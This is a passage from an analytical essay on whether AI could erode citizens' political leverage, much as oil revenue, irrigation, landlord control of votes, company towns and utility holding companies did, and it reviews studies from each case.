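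The clearest sign of displacement is among people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs, while overall employment kept growing. Some of these young workers may have found other jobs, so the 13 per cent does not measure unemployment. Employers may also have cut junior hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, such as high interest rates, but these would explain the relative fall only if they affected the exposed jobs more than others.

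*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) rules out all but very small effects of chatbots on the pay and hours of the Danish workers it studied. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their data come from the first two years after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own.

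Most companies have also yet to adopt AI. Sanneh reports in *Fed's Barr outlines AI risks to finance, labor market* that in February 2026 Barr cited a study in which only 17 per cent of firms used AI. A firm can count as a user even if AI does very little of its work. The lack of widespread displacement is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once the other firms adopt it.

AI could also make people more valuable to employers. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) raised the possibility that AI will make workers more productive and benefit those on low and middle incomes most. Citizens could then gain leverage, because the economy would lose more if they stopped working.

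These figures measure early effects on pay and jobs, not lost bargaining power. Under the bargaining rule, citizens lose leverage as soon as the state could manage without them, even if everyone is still at work. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, which is a more direct sign of that leverage. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67 per cent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent in Britain. By that measure, both governments still depend heavily on their people's work.

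### Whether votes depend on economic need

People who lose their jobs keep their votes, and a state that collects less tax from wages still has the legal power to tax companies. If most people lost their wages to AI, a majority would have a strong reason to elect a government that used this power. Lost income therefore does not by itself mean lost political influence. The usual reply is that people won and kept the vote because rulers needed them as workers and soldiers. If that is true, the right to vote may be less secure once rulers no longer need them.

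Moritz von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and why they lasted, then considers how automation might affect each cause. Von Knebel treats fear of revolt and the need for armies as two parts of one security explanation. The table lists them separately because the evidence for them differs.

| Proposed cause | Evidence | Possible effect of automation |
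|---|---|---|
| Growth reduced inequality, so the rich had less to fear from voters | Strong correlation between wealth and democracy, but the direction of cause is uncertain | More growth, but perhaps more inequality |
| Rulers feared revolt | Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic | Better surveillance for governments, but perhaps cheap drones for rebels |
| Rulers needed large armies and taxes to pay for wars | Most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars | States need fewer soldiers but may still need war taxes |
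| Employers needed educated workers | Democracy often spread along with industry | A small number of specialists may be enough |
| Democracies perform better economically | Income per person rises by about 20 per cent after a country becomes democratic, though a link with innovation is disputed | Automated research may work equally well in autocracies |
| Democracies win more wars | They choose their wars more carefully and have more motivated soldiers | Automated weapons make motivation less important |
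| Democracies handle information better | Soviet planners could not process enough of it | AI could help central planners |

The need for soldiers is the best support for the reply. Governments that asked people to risk their lives often had to offer political rights in return, and the timing of suffrage laws fits that explanation. The argument about education is weaker because schooling takes decades to produce benefits, which then spread across the whole economy. As von Knebel points out, an individual factory owner therefore had little to gain from supporting it.

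Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, but his evidence is mixed. He compares modern rates of gun ownership, which are weak evidence of what a British minister feared in the 1830s. He also cites research finding that political elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to prevent unrest.

The scope of the review also favours explanations based on rulers' interests, because it concentrates on transitions that rulers began or assisted and leaves out revolutions. It largely omits the influence of democratic neighbours and of earlier experience with political pluralism, which could protect elections even in an economy that needed few workers. Von Knebel warns that modern democracy is too recent to provide large samples.

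People may keep the vote after a need that helped them win it has passed. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough for the draft was old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. By then politicians were competing for their support, and every party that expected to benefit from their votes would have fought an attempt to take the right away. The government still needed young people as military volunteers and workers, however, so the example shows only that a right can outlast one of the needs behind it.

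A government's economic and military need for its citizens probably matters most after it has begun to undermine elections. Von Knebel cites a study by Boese and colleagues in which only a fifth of democracies that began to slide into autocracy avoided a breakdown. The study also found that economic development makes such a slide less likely to start but does not help once it is under way. Opponents who can no longer count on fair elections can still call a general strike or hope that soldiers will disobey, but they lose both options if machines do the work and the fighting.

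Ordinary elections might therefore continue much as before, and in November 2026 American voters could still use them to restrict data centres. But citizens would have less protection against a government that ignored the result. A legislature could try to replace some of that protection while it still had the power to, for instance by requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders. An AI army that reliably obeyed such a law might protect elections better than human soldiers do, but one that obeyed a single person would remove the protection altogether.

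Voters themselves may also turn against democracy. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30 per cent in 1933, the year Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Greece, Portugal and Spain as unemployment rose after the eurozone crisis. Rapid job losses could turn voters against democracy even if the economy as a whole still depended on human work.

### When firms own the machines

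In many oil states, the government owns the oil and receives the income directly. A state that owned its country's compute could likewise pay for its police and ministries without taxing workers or companies. If private firms own the compute, they receive the income, and the state has to tax them for its share. The state may then depend less on its citizens and more on those firms.

Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of OECD countries in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. Suppose a government gets 11.5 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes and 46 per cent from taxes on employment, as Britain does. If it lost half of its employment taxes, it would have to triple corporate taxes to 34.5 per cent of its original revenue to make up the loss from them alone. By comparison, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil.

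Restrepo's model shows how far leverage could shift from workers to the firms that control compute. In the last row of the table above, all the workers together could withhold 1 per cent of output. A firm with a quarter of the compute, roughly Google's share of the world total, could withhold nearly 25 per cent. The firm's threat to build its next data centres elsewhere is more believable than a threat to switch off its machines, because switching them off would lose it income and the state might seize them. Chips need replacing every few years, so the state would soon notice if the firm built elsewhere.

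The firms that control the compute would share the income with chipmakers, lenders and shareholders, and competition could pass some of it on to customers through lower prices. Many people own shares through pension funds, but a fund that receives dividends from Microsoft does not decide who may use Microsoft's machines. Wealth is also unequal. Dorrell describes International Monetary Fund research on British households, in which the workers with the highest incomes held the most wealth and stood to gain most if AI raised the returns on capital.

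Separation between the state and the firms could help citizens. Officials who want to tax powerful companies need public support, so they have a reason to listen to voters even when voters pay little in taxes. Companies can also refuse to assist a government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Defense Department over surveillance and weapons. But Dorrell warns that governments that depend on money from technology companies may start to answer to a narrower group of corporate interests. Much would depend on whether officials feared losing an election more than losing the investment.

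The owners also depend on the law, because they control their data centres only while courts and police enforce their title. If legal rights lost their force once nobody needed the people who held them, the owners' rights would be in danger along with the voters'. A government with an automated army could take the machines and hire people to run them. The owners would be safer than ordinary citizens only as long as the state needed something else from them, such as better models or the next generation of chips.

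Owners who can move their wealth have less reason to attack democracy, because they can escape high taxes. In the research von Knebel reviews, this helps explain why elites in countries with mobile capital accepted elections while those in oil states often did not. Von Knebel fears that compute will resemble oil. A finished data centre is hard to move, but a company can make its next investment in another country. If AI firms keep that freedom, they may have little reason to oppose elections, but voters will also find it harder to tax them.

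## Oil revenue and democracy

Some oil states have paid for most of their spending without taxing their people's work, so their history is the best available guide to what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' money. The intelligence curse takes its name and much of its logic from these states. Most of the evidence concerns the link from citizens to the state, but some concerns the link from the state to firms, because private companies controlled most of the international oil trade until governments took it over in the 1970s.

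In 1970, Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning of a state that receives large rents from foreigners. A rent is income well above the cost of producing something. Hazem Beblawi later added that the government must receive the rents directly and that only a few people work to produce them. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) names seven states, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya, where oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue.

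### How oil revenue can protect a ruler

Taxes give people a reason to ask what their government does with the money. Many historians trace demands for representation in early modern England and France to kings' attempts to raise revenue. A ruler with enough oil can govern without taxing people. Ross cites research finding that the governments of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, doubts that taxes have encouraged democracy in the region. He argues that heavy taxation there caused revolts, but that these did not turn into demands for democracy.

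A government can also use oil money to buy consent. People who live on its jobs, subsidies and contracts have something to lose by opposing it. Some researchers believe Mexico's oil boom of the 1970s helped keep one party in power. A government may also use the money to prevent an opposition from organising, by setting up its own civic groups and closing independent ones. According to Kiren Chaudhry, Middle Eastern governments did this deliberately in the 1970s.

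A ruler who cannot buy the public's consent may be able to use oil revenue to pay for repression. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. Iran's shah also spent much of his country's oil income on the armed forces, but a revolution overthrew him in 1979.

This is easier because oil production needs few workers. In *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes a ruler who hires foreign contractors to extract the oil and uses the proceeds to pay security forces. Industrial growth, by contrast, tends to create a large group of educated people with specialised skills, who are used to making decisions at work and can bargain with those in power.

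### Coal miners and oil workers

Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon Democracy* (2011) argues that the way a fuel reaches its users affects how much power workers have. Miners dug coal underground, where managers could not easily watch them. In Britain, coal mining employed more than a million people before the First World War. Railway and dock workers carried the coal along a few fixed routes to the factories, power stations and ships that burned it. A strike anywhere along these routes could stop much of the economy, and Mitchell credits this power with helping workers in industrial countries win the vote, union recognition and social insurance.

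Oil requires far fewer workers than coal. Pumps push it through pipelines, and its workers stay above ground, where managers can supervise them. Tankers can change course at sea, so a strike in one port does less damage if buyers can get their oil from another. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged western Europe to switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners' unions.

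There are exceptions for both oil and coal. Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978, stopped most of the country's exports and helped bring down the shah. Thatcher's government defeated the British miners after building up a reserve of coal. Workers' power seems to have depended as much on whether their opponents had an alternative supply as on the fuel itself.

A data centre is more like an oil terminal than a coal mine because it has a small permanent staff, and if they walked out, its owner could send much of the work to another site. But it also needs a large workforce to build it and a constant supply of electricity through a fixed connection, so construction crews and power workers probably have more leverage over its owner than the permanent staff do.

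### The statistical dispute

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10, measured its fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and estimated how those exports affected the score five years later. His model allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the country's earlier score. Each additional percentage point of fuel exports lowered the later score by about 0.035 points. Kuwait, Nigeria and Angola exported fuel worth about 45 per cent of GDP, so by this estimate their oil lowered their scores by around 1.5 points.

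Exports of food and other farm products, which employ more people and bring the state less money, did no such harm. The estimated damage was also greater in poor countries. New oil exports of $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Ross then added measures of the proposed mechanisms to the model. If oil harms democracy by keeping taxes low, for example, its estimated effect should shrink once the model controls for taxes.

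| Mechanism | What Ross measured | Oil's estimated effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of revenue from taxes on goods, income, profits and capital gains | 17% smaller |
| Buying consent | Government consumption as a share of GDP | 7% smaller |
| Preventing independent groups | Government's share of the economy | unchanged |
| Repression | Military spending as a share of national income | 6% smaller |
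| Repression | Soldiers as a share of the workforce | 7% larger |

These tests are crude, and most of the effect remained after each of them. Taxes accounted for more of it than the other factors tested, but Ross found that their influence on democracy had faded two or three years after a change in taxes.

The study's measure of oil dependence, oil exports as a share of the economy, also has a weakness. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, but one has an economy of $20 billion and the other an economy of $100 billion, the first appears five times as dependent on oil, perhaps only because a bad government has held back its other industries. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time.

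Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tested whether a country becomes less democratic when its own oil income rises. They suspected that some permanent feature of a country, such as a history of weak institutions, could cause both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy, so they used models that remove permanent differences between countries. Using data from 1800 to 2006, with 163 countries in the main model, they found no harmful effect on democracy.

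They also examined 53 resource-dependent countries one at a time. Resource income and democracy moved in opposite directions in only 8, rose and fell together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and raised two objections. One was that the country-by-country comparison had no control group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more so. Looking only at the oil states' gains could therefore hide a harmful effect of oil on democracy.

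The other objection was that two centuries of data hide a recent change. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did so in 1949. Andersen and Ross therefore compared how often countries became democratic before and after 1980. Their figures give the chance of a transition to democracy in any one year:

| Period | Less than $100 of oil income per person | More than $100 | More than $500 |
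|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

The yearly gap after 1980 adds up to a large difference over time. A country with a 3.70 per cent chance of a transition each year has a 56 per cent chance of at least one in 22 years. At 1.56 per cent a year the chance is 29 per cent, and at 0.74 per cent it is 15 per cent.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies kept most of the rents from oil outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Dictators with this income could resist the democratic movements of the following two decades. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove this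 explanation. Oil prices also rose steeply in the 1970s, so it is hard to separate the effect of government ownership from that of higher prices.

Their result holds when they compare each country only with its own past, which answers part of Haber and Menaldo's criticism. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the year they choose for the break. A rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. Oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984, so other influences matter far more.

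An average can also conceal large differences between countries. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 oil countries separately. They compared each one with a "synthetic" country, a weighted average of countries without large discoveries whose earlier history closely matched its own. Any later gap between the two is their estimate of oil's effect. To check whether similar gaps could appear by chance, they repeated the analysis for each comparison country as if it had also made a large discovery.

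The event was the peak of oil discoveries, after which new finds declined. Masi and Ricciuti expected rulers to guard the remaining oil more closely from then on. On average, democracy ended up 8 per cent below the synthetic level, for example at a score of 0.46 instead of 0.50. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic before the peak, showed no significant change, while Gabon became an exception after a period of political reform. The other nine countries did worse than their synthetic counterparts. The pattern suggests that existing democracy protects a country, although two countries are a small sample.

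Oil can make people better off while weakening their political influence. Brock Smith's *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013) found that major resource discoveries since 1950 raised income per person and education levels and reduced infant mortality, but harmed democratic institutions. This is close to the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Oil seems to help existing dictatorships last. This claim is narrower than the one Ross tested in 2001, but it has held up best, and Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse* summarises his later review of the research in the same way. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is much weaker. Latin America is an exception even to the narrower claim. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they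 had oil. Dunning argues that in very unequal countries, oil revenue can pay for public spending that the rich would otherwise have to fund, so they have less to fear from elections.

### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Dictators with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog (2023) compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each spent the following decades under one ruler. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89.

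Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil normally keep the money for themselves and a small circle of supporters, but share it widely when they fear that the population might overthrow them. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar and rapidly expanded public services. President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea faced no comparable popular threat, and his entourage kept the oil money.

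Timing may explain part of the contrast. Oman had exported oil since 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's large offshore fields began producing only in the mid-1990s, so Equatorial Guinea had much less time to build clinics before 2010. But by then it had received large revenues for more than a decade, and its death rate was still higher than in much poorer countries nearby.

If fear of revolt explains Oman's generosity, citizens with no vote can still have leverage over a state that doesn't need their taxes. They keep that leverage only as long as a revolt could succeed, and automated surveillance and weapons might make that impossible.

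Norway's government also receives and shares large oil revenues, but the country was a stable democracy long before it found oil in the late 1960s. Since independence in 1905, it had had honest officials, reliable courts and a press that scrutinised the government. In 1995, fuel exports were worth 13.5 per cent of its GDP, a larger share than Iran's in 1983. Its public fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per resident. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to the finance ministry, finds it hard to say how far countries without such institutions could copy Norway.

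Norway's strong institutions have shared its oil windfall, which is encouraging for democracies that expect a large new income from AI. But the Norwegian government still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil, compared with about 25 per cent in Saudi Arabia, so it still needs its people's work. No oil state has tested whether strong institutions would survive once the state no longer needed that work.

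### How far compute resembles oil

Governments own most of the oil in the countries where oil seems to have protected dictators, while private firms own most AI compute. If Andersen and Ross are right about the effect of ownership, private ownership gives citizens more power over the state. An elected government would have to pass tax laws before it could fund itself with income from compute, and voters could influence those laws.

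However, private ownership weakens the state's position against the firms. After Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951, the major oil companies boycotted Iranian oil, and two years later Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister. A government might take over its country's data centres to escape such pressure. The income from them could then make it less dependent on its citizens too, as happened with many governments that took over their oil.

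Taxing private owners could also make a government less accountable, as oil money can, if a few AI firms paid most of the tax. Ross combined taxes on profits with taxes on wages and sales, so his results cannot show whether revenue from such firms would have that effect.

Oil can stay in the ground for decades, but chips have to be manufactured and then replaced. If servers last six years and a country's stock is evenly spread in age, the country will lose half its compute within three years of being cut off from new servers. A ruler who relies on compute must therefore stay on good terms with chipmakers, lenders and engineers. This strengthens citizens who belong to those groups, but they are few, and most countries have hardly any. Chips have one advantage over oil as a source of government revenue, because their owners can keep replacing them with better ones. Oil eventually runs out,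 which gives states such as Saudi Arabia a reason to prepare their people for other work.

A general who seizes an oil state gains control of its oil, whereas one who seized a country full of data centres would get only the existing machines, because companies could put the next ones elsewhere. This makes a coup less rewarding, which helps protect elections. However, firms that can build elsewhere are also harder to tax, which weakens citizens.

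Oil exporters can sell to foreigners even if their own people are too poor to buy anything. AI firms also sell abroad, but many of their customers are at home, and those customers have some influence while they have money to spend. Ng doubts this influence is enough. The investor Marc Andreessen pointed out that Tesla wants to sell its cars to as many people as possible, and Ng replies that it sells them only to people who earn enough to afford one. AI firms could also come to sell mainly to governments and other companies.

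For now, the United States looks much more like Norway than like Equatorial Guinea, because it is a rich democracy whose government still depends heavily on taxing people's work. The comparison with oil dictatorships fits Abu Dhabi better. Its rulers already have a large oil income and do not face competitive elections, though their planned data-centre campus, unlike their oil, depends on American chips.

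AI may still endanger citizens more than studies of oil suggest, because oil brings in money but doesn't replace workers. An oil state's ruler still has to hire teachers, clerks, police officers and soldiers. AI might replace many of these people, which would weaken citizens more than any of the other differences between AI and oil. In February 1979 Iran's army commanders declared their forces neutral, and the last government appointed by the shah fell the same day. The shah had spent oil revenue on those forces for years, but he still needed people to obey his orders.

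## Water, land, company towns and electricity

Oil gives its owner money, but someone who owns the local water, farmland, housing or electricity can also threaten to withhold something people need every day. That is closer to the leverage a cloud company has over its customers. Landlords and mining companies used such threats to control how people voted or whether they could organise, which weakened the link from citizens to the state. Electricity companies mainly tried to influence legislators and public opinion, which affected the link from the state to firms.

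### Irrigation and autocracy

Farmers in a dry region may depend on a canal for water, unlike those who can rely on rain, and whoever guards the point where the canal leaves the river can cut off every farm below it. The historian Karl Wittfogel argued in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that large waterworks needed central direction, which gave the rulers who provided it unusual power over their subjects.

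Landlords could gain as much from a canal as kings did. An early version of *Irrigation and Autocracy* (Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, 2012) cites a geographer's account of early twentieth-century Persia, where wealthy families bought desert land, paid for waterworks and attracted hundreds of tenants. The tenants had so few other sources of water that the families could treat them almost as slaves. Irrigation also made harvests easier to predict. Egyptian officials could estimate the crop from the height of the Nile flood and set taxes in advance, so rulers had less need to bargain with taxpayers. A landlord who knew how much water a plot had received could also tell whether the tenant had delivered the full harvest.

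To test whether this history still affects politics, researchers cannot simply compare irrigated countries with others. Autocrats may be better at forcing people to dig canals, in which case autocracy would explain the irrigation. Rich countries can also afford more of it. Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017), in the published *Irrigation and Autocracy*, avoided both problems by measuring how useful irrigation could be, whether or not anyone had built it. The 2012 version defines the measure as

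irrigation potential = (arable land where irrigation would more than double the harvest) / (all arable land).

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization used data on soil, sunlight, temperature, rainfall and nearby sources of water to estimate how much irrigation would increase harvests. Egypt scores 1, Argentina 0.42 and the United Kingdom 0. Governments don't choose their country's climate, so autocrats building more canals cannot explain a link between this score and autocracy. The researchers checked the score against records of 312 premodern farming societies and found that it predicted which of them irrigated their fields, but only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.31.

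In the published study, countries whose farming depended on irrigation scored about six points lower on a 21-point democracy scale than countries with rain-fed farming. In the 2012 version, the difference between countries with no irrigation potential and those with full potential was 9.7 points before controlling for other influences, and around 7 in most comparisons that controlled for them. At 7 points, the difference in irrigation potential between Algeria (0.79) and Turkey (0.08) would account for about 5 points, the entire gap between their democracy scores in 2010. The estimate held when Bentzen and colleagues controlled for oil production and income. It was about twice as large among countries that had never been colonies, perhaps because colonial rulers elsewhere had replaced the older institutions.

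The method rules out reverse causation, but hot, dry countries may share some other trait that favours autocracy. The result held when Bentzen and colleagues controlled for rainfall, temperature, soil and distance from the equator. However, many of the high-scoring countries are neighbours in North Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia and share much of their history, so the data contain fewer independent cases than countries.

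Evidence from ancient Iraq contradicts the bleakest reading of Wittfogel, in which states began as a way to exploit farmers. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) studies places that lost their water when a river changed course. The first governments appeared where the river had moved away and farmers had to dig canals together, whereas rulers who wanted to take crops should have preferred land that was still fertile. In a 2023 American Economic Association interview, *Testing two theories of the origin of government*, Leander Heldring adds that cities later centralised the means of enforcement, which created an imbalance of power. People can therefore lose control of a shared system that they set up for good reasons.

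Farmers sometimes avoided this by running the canals themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described several such systems, some centuries old, though Bentzen and colleagues think most were short-lived and easy for a ruler to seize. Cheap drilling and pumps eventually let many farmers reach groundwater without using anyone's canal, but by then a few families often owned most of the land. ScienceNordic's *Irrigation is the source of inequality* reports that the same team later found that land ownership in the early and mid-twentieth century was most unequal in regions with high irrigation potential. Owners had turned control of water into wealth and political position, which they could keep after that control mattered less.

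### Chilean landlords and the secret ballot

Until the late 1950s, large landowners in central Chile controlled many of their workers' votes. The workers, called *inquilinos*, lived on the estate and often had the same jobs as their parents. Each party printed its own ballots, so anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot. Only people who could read and write could register, and landowners taught their workers to sign their names so they would qualify. On election day the landowner went with all of them to vote.

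*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) explains why parties bought votes from landlords and seldom from the workers themselves. A landlord cannot watch every worker all day, so he offers a job somewhat better than workers could find elsewhere and dismisses anyone who produces too little. Once workers have a good job to lose, he can also control their votes by threatening to dismiss them.

Suppose a left-wing party would pay up to 5 for a vote, and a left-leaning farmer would want another 2 to vote against his convictions. A right-wing party must then pay 7 to a farmer who works for himself. It can buy the vote of a worker with the same views from his landlord for 5, because the landlord doesn't have to compensate the worker in full for voting against his beliefs. The threat of dismissal depends on how much better the job is than the worker's alternatives, so a landlord who treats his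 workers better than other employers would may have more control over them. Most *inquilinos* probably did think they were better off on the estate than they would have been as migrant labourers or in the northern nitrate fields.

In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot that listed every party. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing parties' vote share fell by 16.2 percentage points in municipalities with relatively few *inquilinos* and by 30.3 points in those with more. The 14.1-point difference is a simple estimate of what landlords lost when they could no longer see how their workers voted. In Colchagua province, the right's share fell from 70.2 to 22.5 per cent.

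A statistical model showed a similar pattern. In 1957, the right's share of the vote was about 6 points higher in municipalities where *inquilinos* made up an extra 14 per cent of the electorate. The link was equally strong in 1949 and 1953, so the landlords' advantage was not limited to one election, but it had disappeared by 1965.

Baland and Robinson did not know how individual workers voted, or even how many had registered. If most of the new voters of the 1960s came from other groups, the reform would look more effective than it was. They repeated the analysis under several assumptions about registration, and the results were weaker only under the least plausible ones. The right was also losing support for other reasons, especially to the Christian Democrats, so the comparison between municipalities is more informative than the national decline.

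Land prices provide separate evidence. The blog post *Land and Politics* quotes a follow-up study which found that, after the reform, land prices fell by about 26 per cent in areas where landlords had the most control over their workers. Buyers had apparently been paying for control of the workers' votes as well as for the land.

Historians know little about why Chile's politicians passed the reform. Baland and Robinson think the most likely explanation is that President Carlos Ibáñez, who had won in 1952 with a mixed coalition against the established parties, gambled on breaking the landlords' hold over the countryside. Landlords kept some influence at first. A Conservative won the presidency later in 1958, by 33,416 votes out of more than 1.2 million, and employers could still dismiss workers for visible acts such as joining a protest. Chile's ban on farm unions lasted until the 1960s.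 By 1965 the workers' economic position had barely changed, yet they voted much like everyone else.

### Coal towns

American coal companies controlled housing, shops and often streets. Many mines lay in remote valleys, where a company had to build houses before it could hire anyone. In the early 1920s about four-fifths of West Virginia's coal miners lived in company houses, compared with fewer than a tenth in Illinois and Indiana, where mines were closer to existing towns. Some companies paid advances on wages in scrip, which miners could spend only at the company's shop.

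The economic historian Price Fishback found that company shops usually charged about as much as independent shops nearby, or moderately more, and that most miners still received a substantial part of their pay in cash. He was testing the popular account that high prices kept miners permanently in debt. His evidence, presented in *Soft Coal, Hard Choices* (1992) and earlier articles, came from government surveys of prices, rents, wages and living conditions. He also found that sanitation was no worse in company towns than in comparable independent ones.

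Fishback's explanation is that miners could leave. Thousands of mines competed for workers, recruiters travelled from district to district, and miners moved often. A company that overcharged at its shop had to pay higher wages or lose workers to another mine. He also suggests that renting could suit a miner better than owning a house. A family that had bought one beside the only mine in a valley would lose much of its savings by leaving, and the company could take advantage of that.

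The surveys are better evidence about prices than about miners' freedom. Their averages hide conditions in the worst towns. Moving was also little help in a slump, when most mines were cutting hours. Operators had reason to compete for workers, but most in southern West Virginia opposed unions and supported one another, so a miner could find a better shop in the next valley much more easily than an employer willing to accept a union.

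Companies used housing against unions. A miner could normally live in a company house only while he worked for the company, so his family could lose its home if he went on strike. Many towns had no elected council, and the company could order an organiser off its streets as a trespasser. In Logan County, West Virginia, mine operators paid the wages of sheriff's deputies who kept organisers out. Evictions in nearby Matewan led to a gunfight in 1920 that killed ten people. The following year about 10,000 armed miners marched on Logan, and the fighting ended only when federal troops arrived.

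Even when ballots were secret, companies in company towns could sometimes influence elections by controlling who entered a precinct and what voters heard there. In Huerfano County, Colorado, officials drew several voting precincts entirely on coal-company land, and the companies kept opposition campaigners out. In 1916 the state's supreme court threw out the votes from those precincts and removed the sheriff they had helped to elect.

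National politics did more than local competition to end this control. In 1932 Congress barred federal courts from enforcing contracts in which workers promised not to join a union. A law of June 1933 protected the right to organise, and within months the United Mine Workers had recruited most miners in the southern coalfields. The federal code for the industry banned companies from making miners live in company houses or buy at company shops. Cars and better roads also let miners live farther from the pit, which reduced the companies' leverage even where no law applied.

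### United Fruit in Costa Rica

The United Fruit Company, an American banana producer, controlled land, housing and services on a much larger scale. The working paper *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2019) dates the company's land concession in Costa Rica from 1889 to 1984. By 1905 the country earned as much from exporting bananas as from exporting coffee, according to the historical *Supplement* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022).

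A company that is the main employer in a region can pay low wages because its workers have few alternatives. Méndez and Van Patten's *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (2022) tests whether United Fruit left its region poorer by comparing places just inside the old boundary of its land with places just outside. They argue that the boundary did not follow any earlier difference between the two sides, so a later gap in living standards probably reflects what the company did. In census data from 1973 to 2011, people inside the boundary were better off, even decades after the company had left.

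Company documents suggest that the company built schools, hospitals and other services because managers worried about attracting and keeping workers. It invested more where workers could move more easily. In her comments on the study, Ramondo (2020) says that mobile workers with an attractive outside option offset the company's bargaining power as an employer. *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, a Cato Institute research brief by Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, argues that foreign investment of this kind can make both the region and the country worse off where workers cannot move.

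The comparison measures living standards on two sides of a boundary, but it does not show how Costa Rica would have developed without United Fruit. Workers with good schools could still have little say over the company, and it took a large strike in 1934 for banana workers to win concessions on pay and conditions.

The company had much more political influence in Guatemala, where it was the largest landowner and controlled the main railway and port. In 1952 the government of Jacobo Árbenz began taking uncultivated land from large estates to distribute to peasants. It offered United Fruit about $628,000 for one large tract near the Pacific coast, based on the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million for it on the company's behalf. United Fruit also lobbied in Washington, and in 1954 the CIA organised Árbenz's overthrow. His successor returned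 the land.

Historians disagree about how much United Fruit influenced the 1954 coup in Guatemala, since the American government also feared communism and might have acted without any lobbying. Costa Rica negotiated a higher tax on the company's profits the same year and faced no such coup. Competition for workers could improve the company's schools, but it did not protect an elected government from a foreign state that took the company's side. The US government later limited United Fruit too, settling an antitrust case in 1958 by requiring the company to sell enough of its business to create a competitor.

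### The electricity holding companies

In 1920s America, a household could usually buy electricity from only one company. Many factories could run their own generators instead, and utilities charged factories much less, partly because delivering a lot of power to one site is cheaper than wiring a street of houses. A householder who thought the price unfair could only do without, move or complain to a regulator.

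By 1932 eight holding companies controlled about three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry, a share close to the 71 per cent of AI compute that the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025. A holding company owns shares in other companies, and a pyramid of several layers let a few people control local utilities with very little of their own money.

Suppose that a utility worth $100 million has raised half of its money from bonds, a quarter from preferred shares without votes and a quarter from ordinary shares with votes. A holding company can control it by buying just over half of the voting shares. If that company and the one above it raise their own money in the same proportions, control becomes cheaper at each level:

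| Company | Its value | Approximate cost of controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Local utility | $100 million | $12.5 million |
| First holding company | $12.5 million | $1.56 million |
| Second holding company | $1.56 million | $195,000 |

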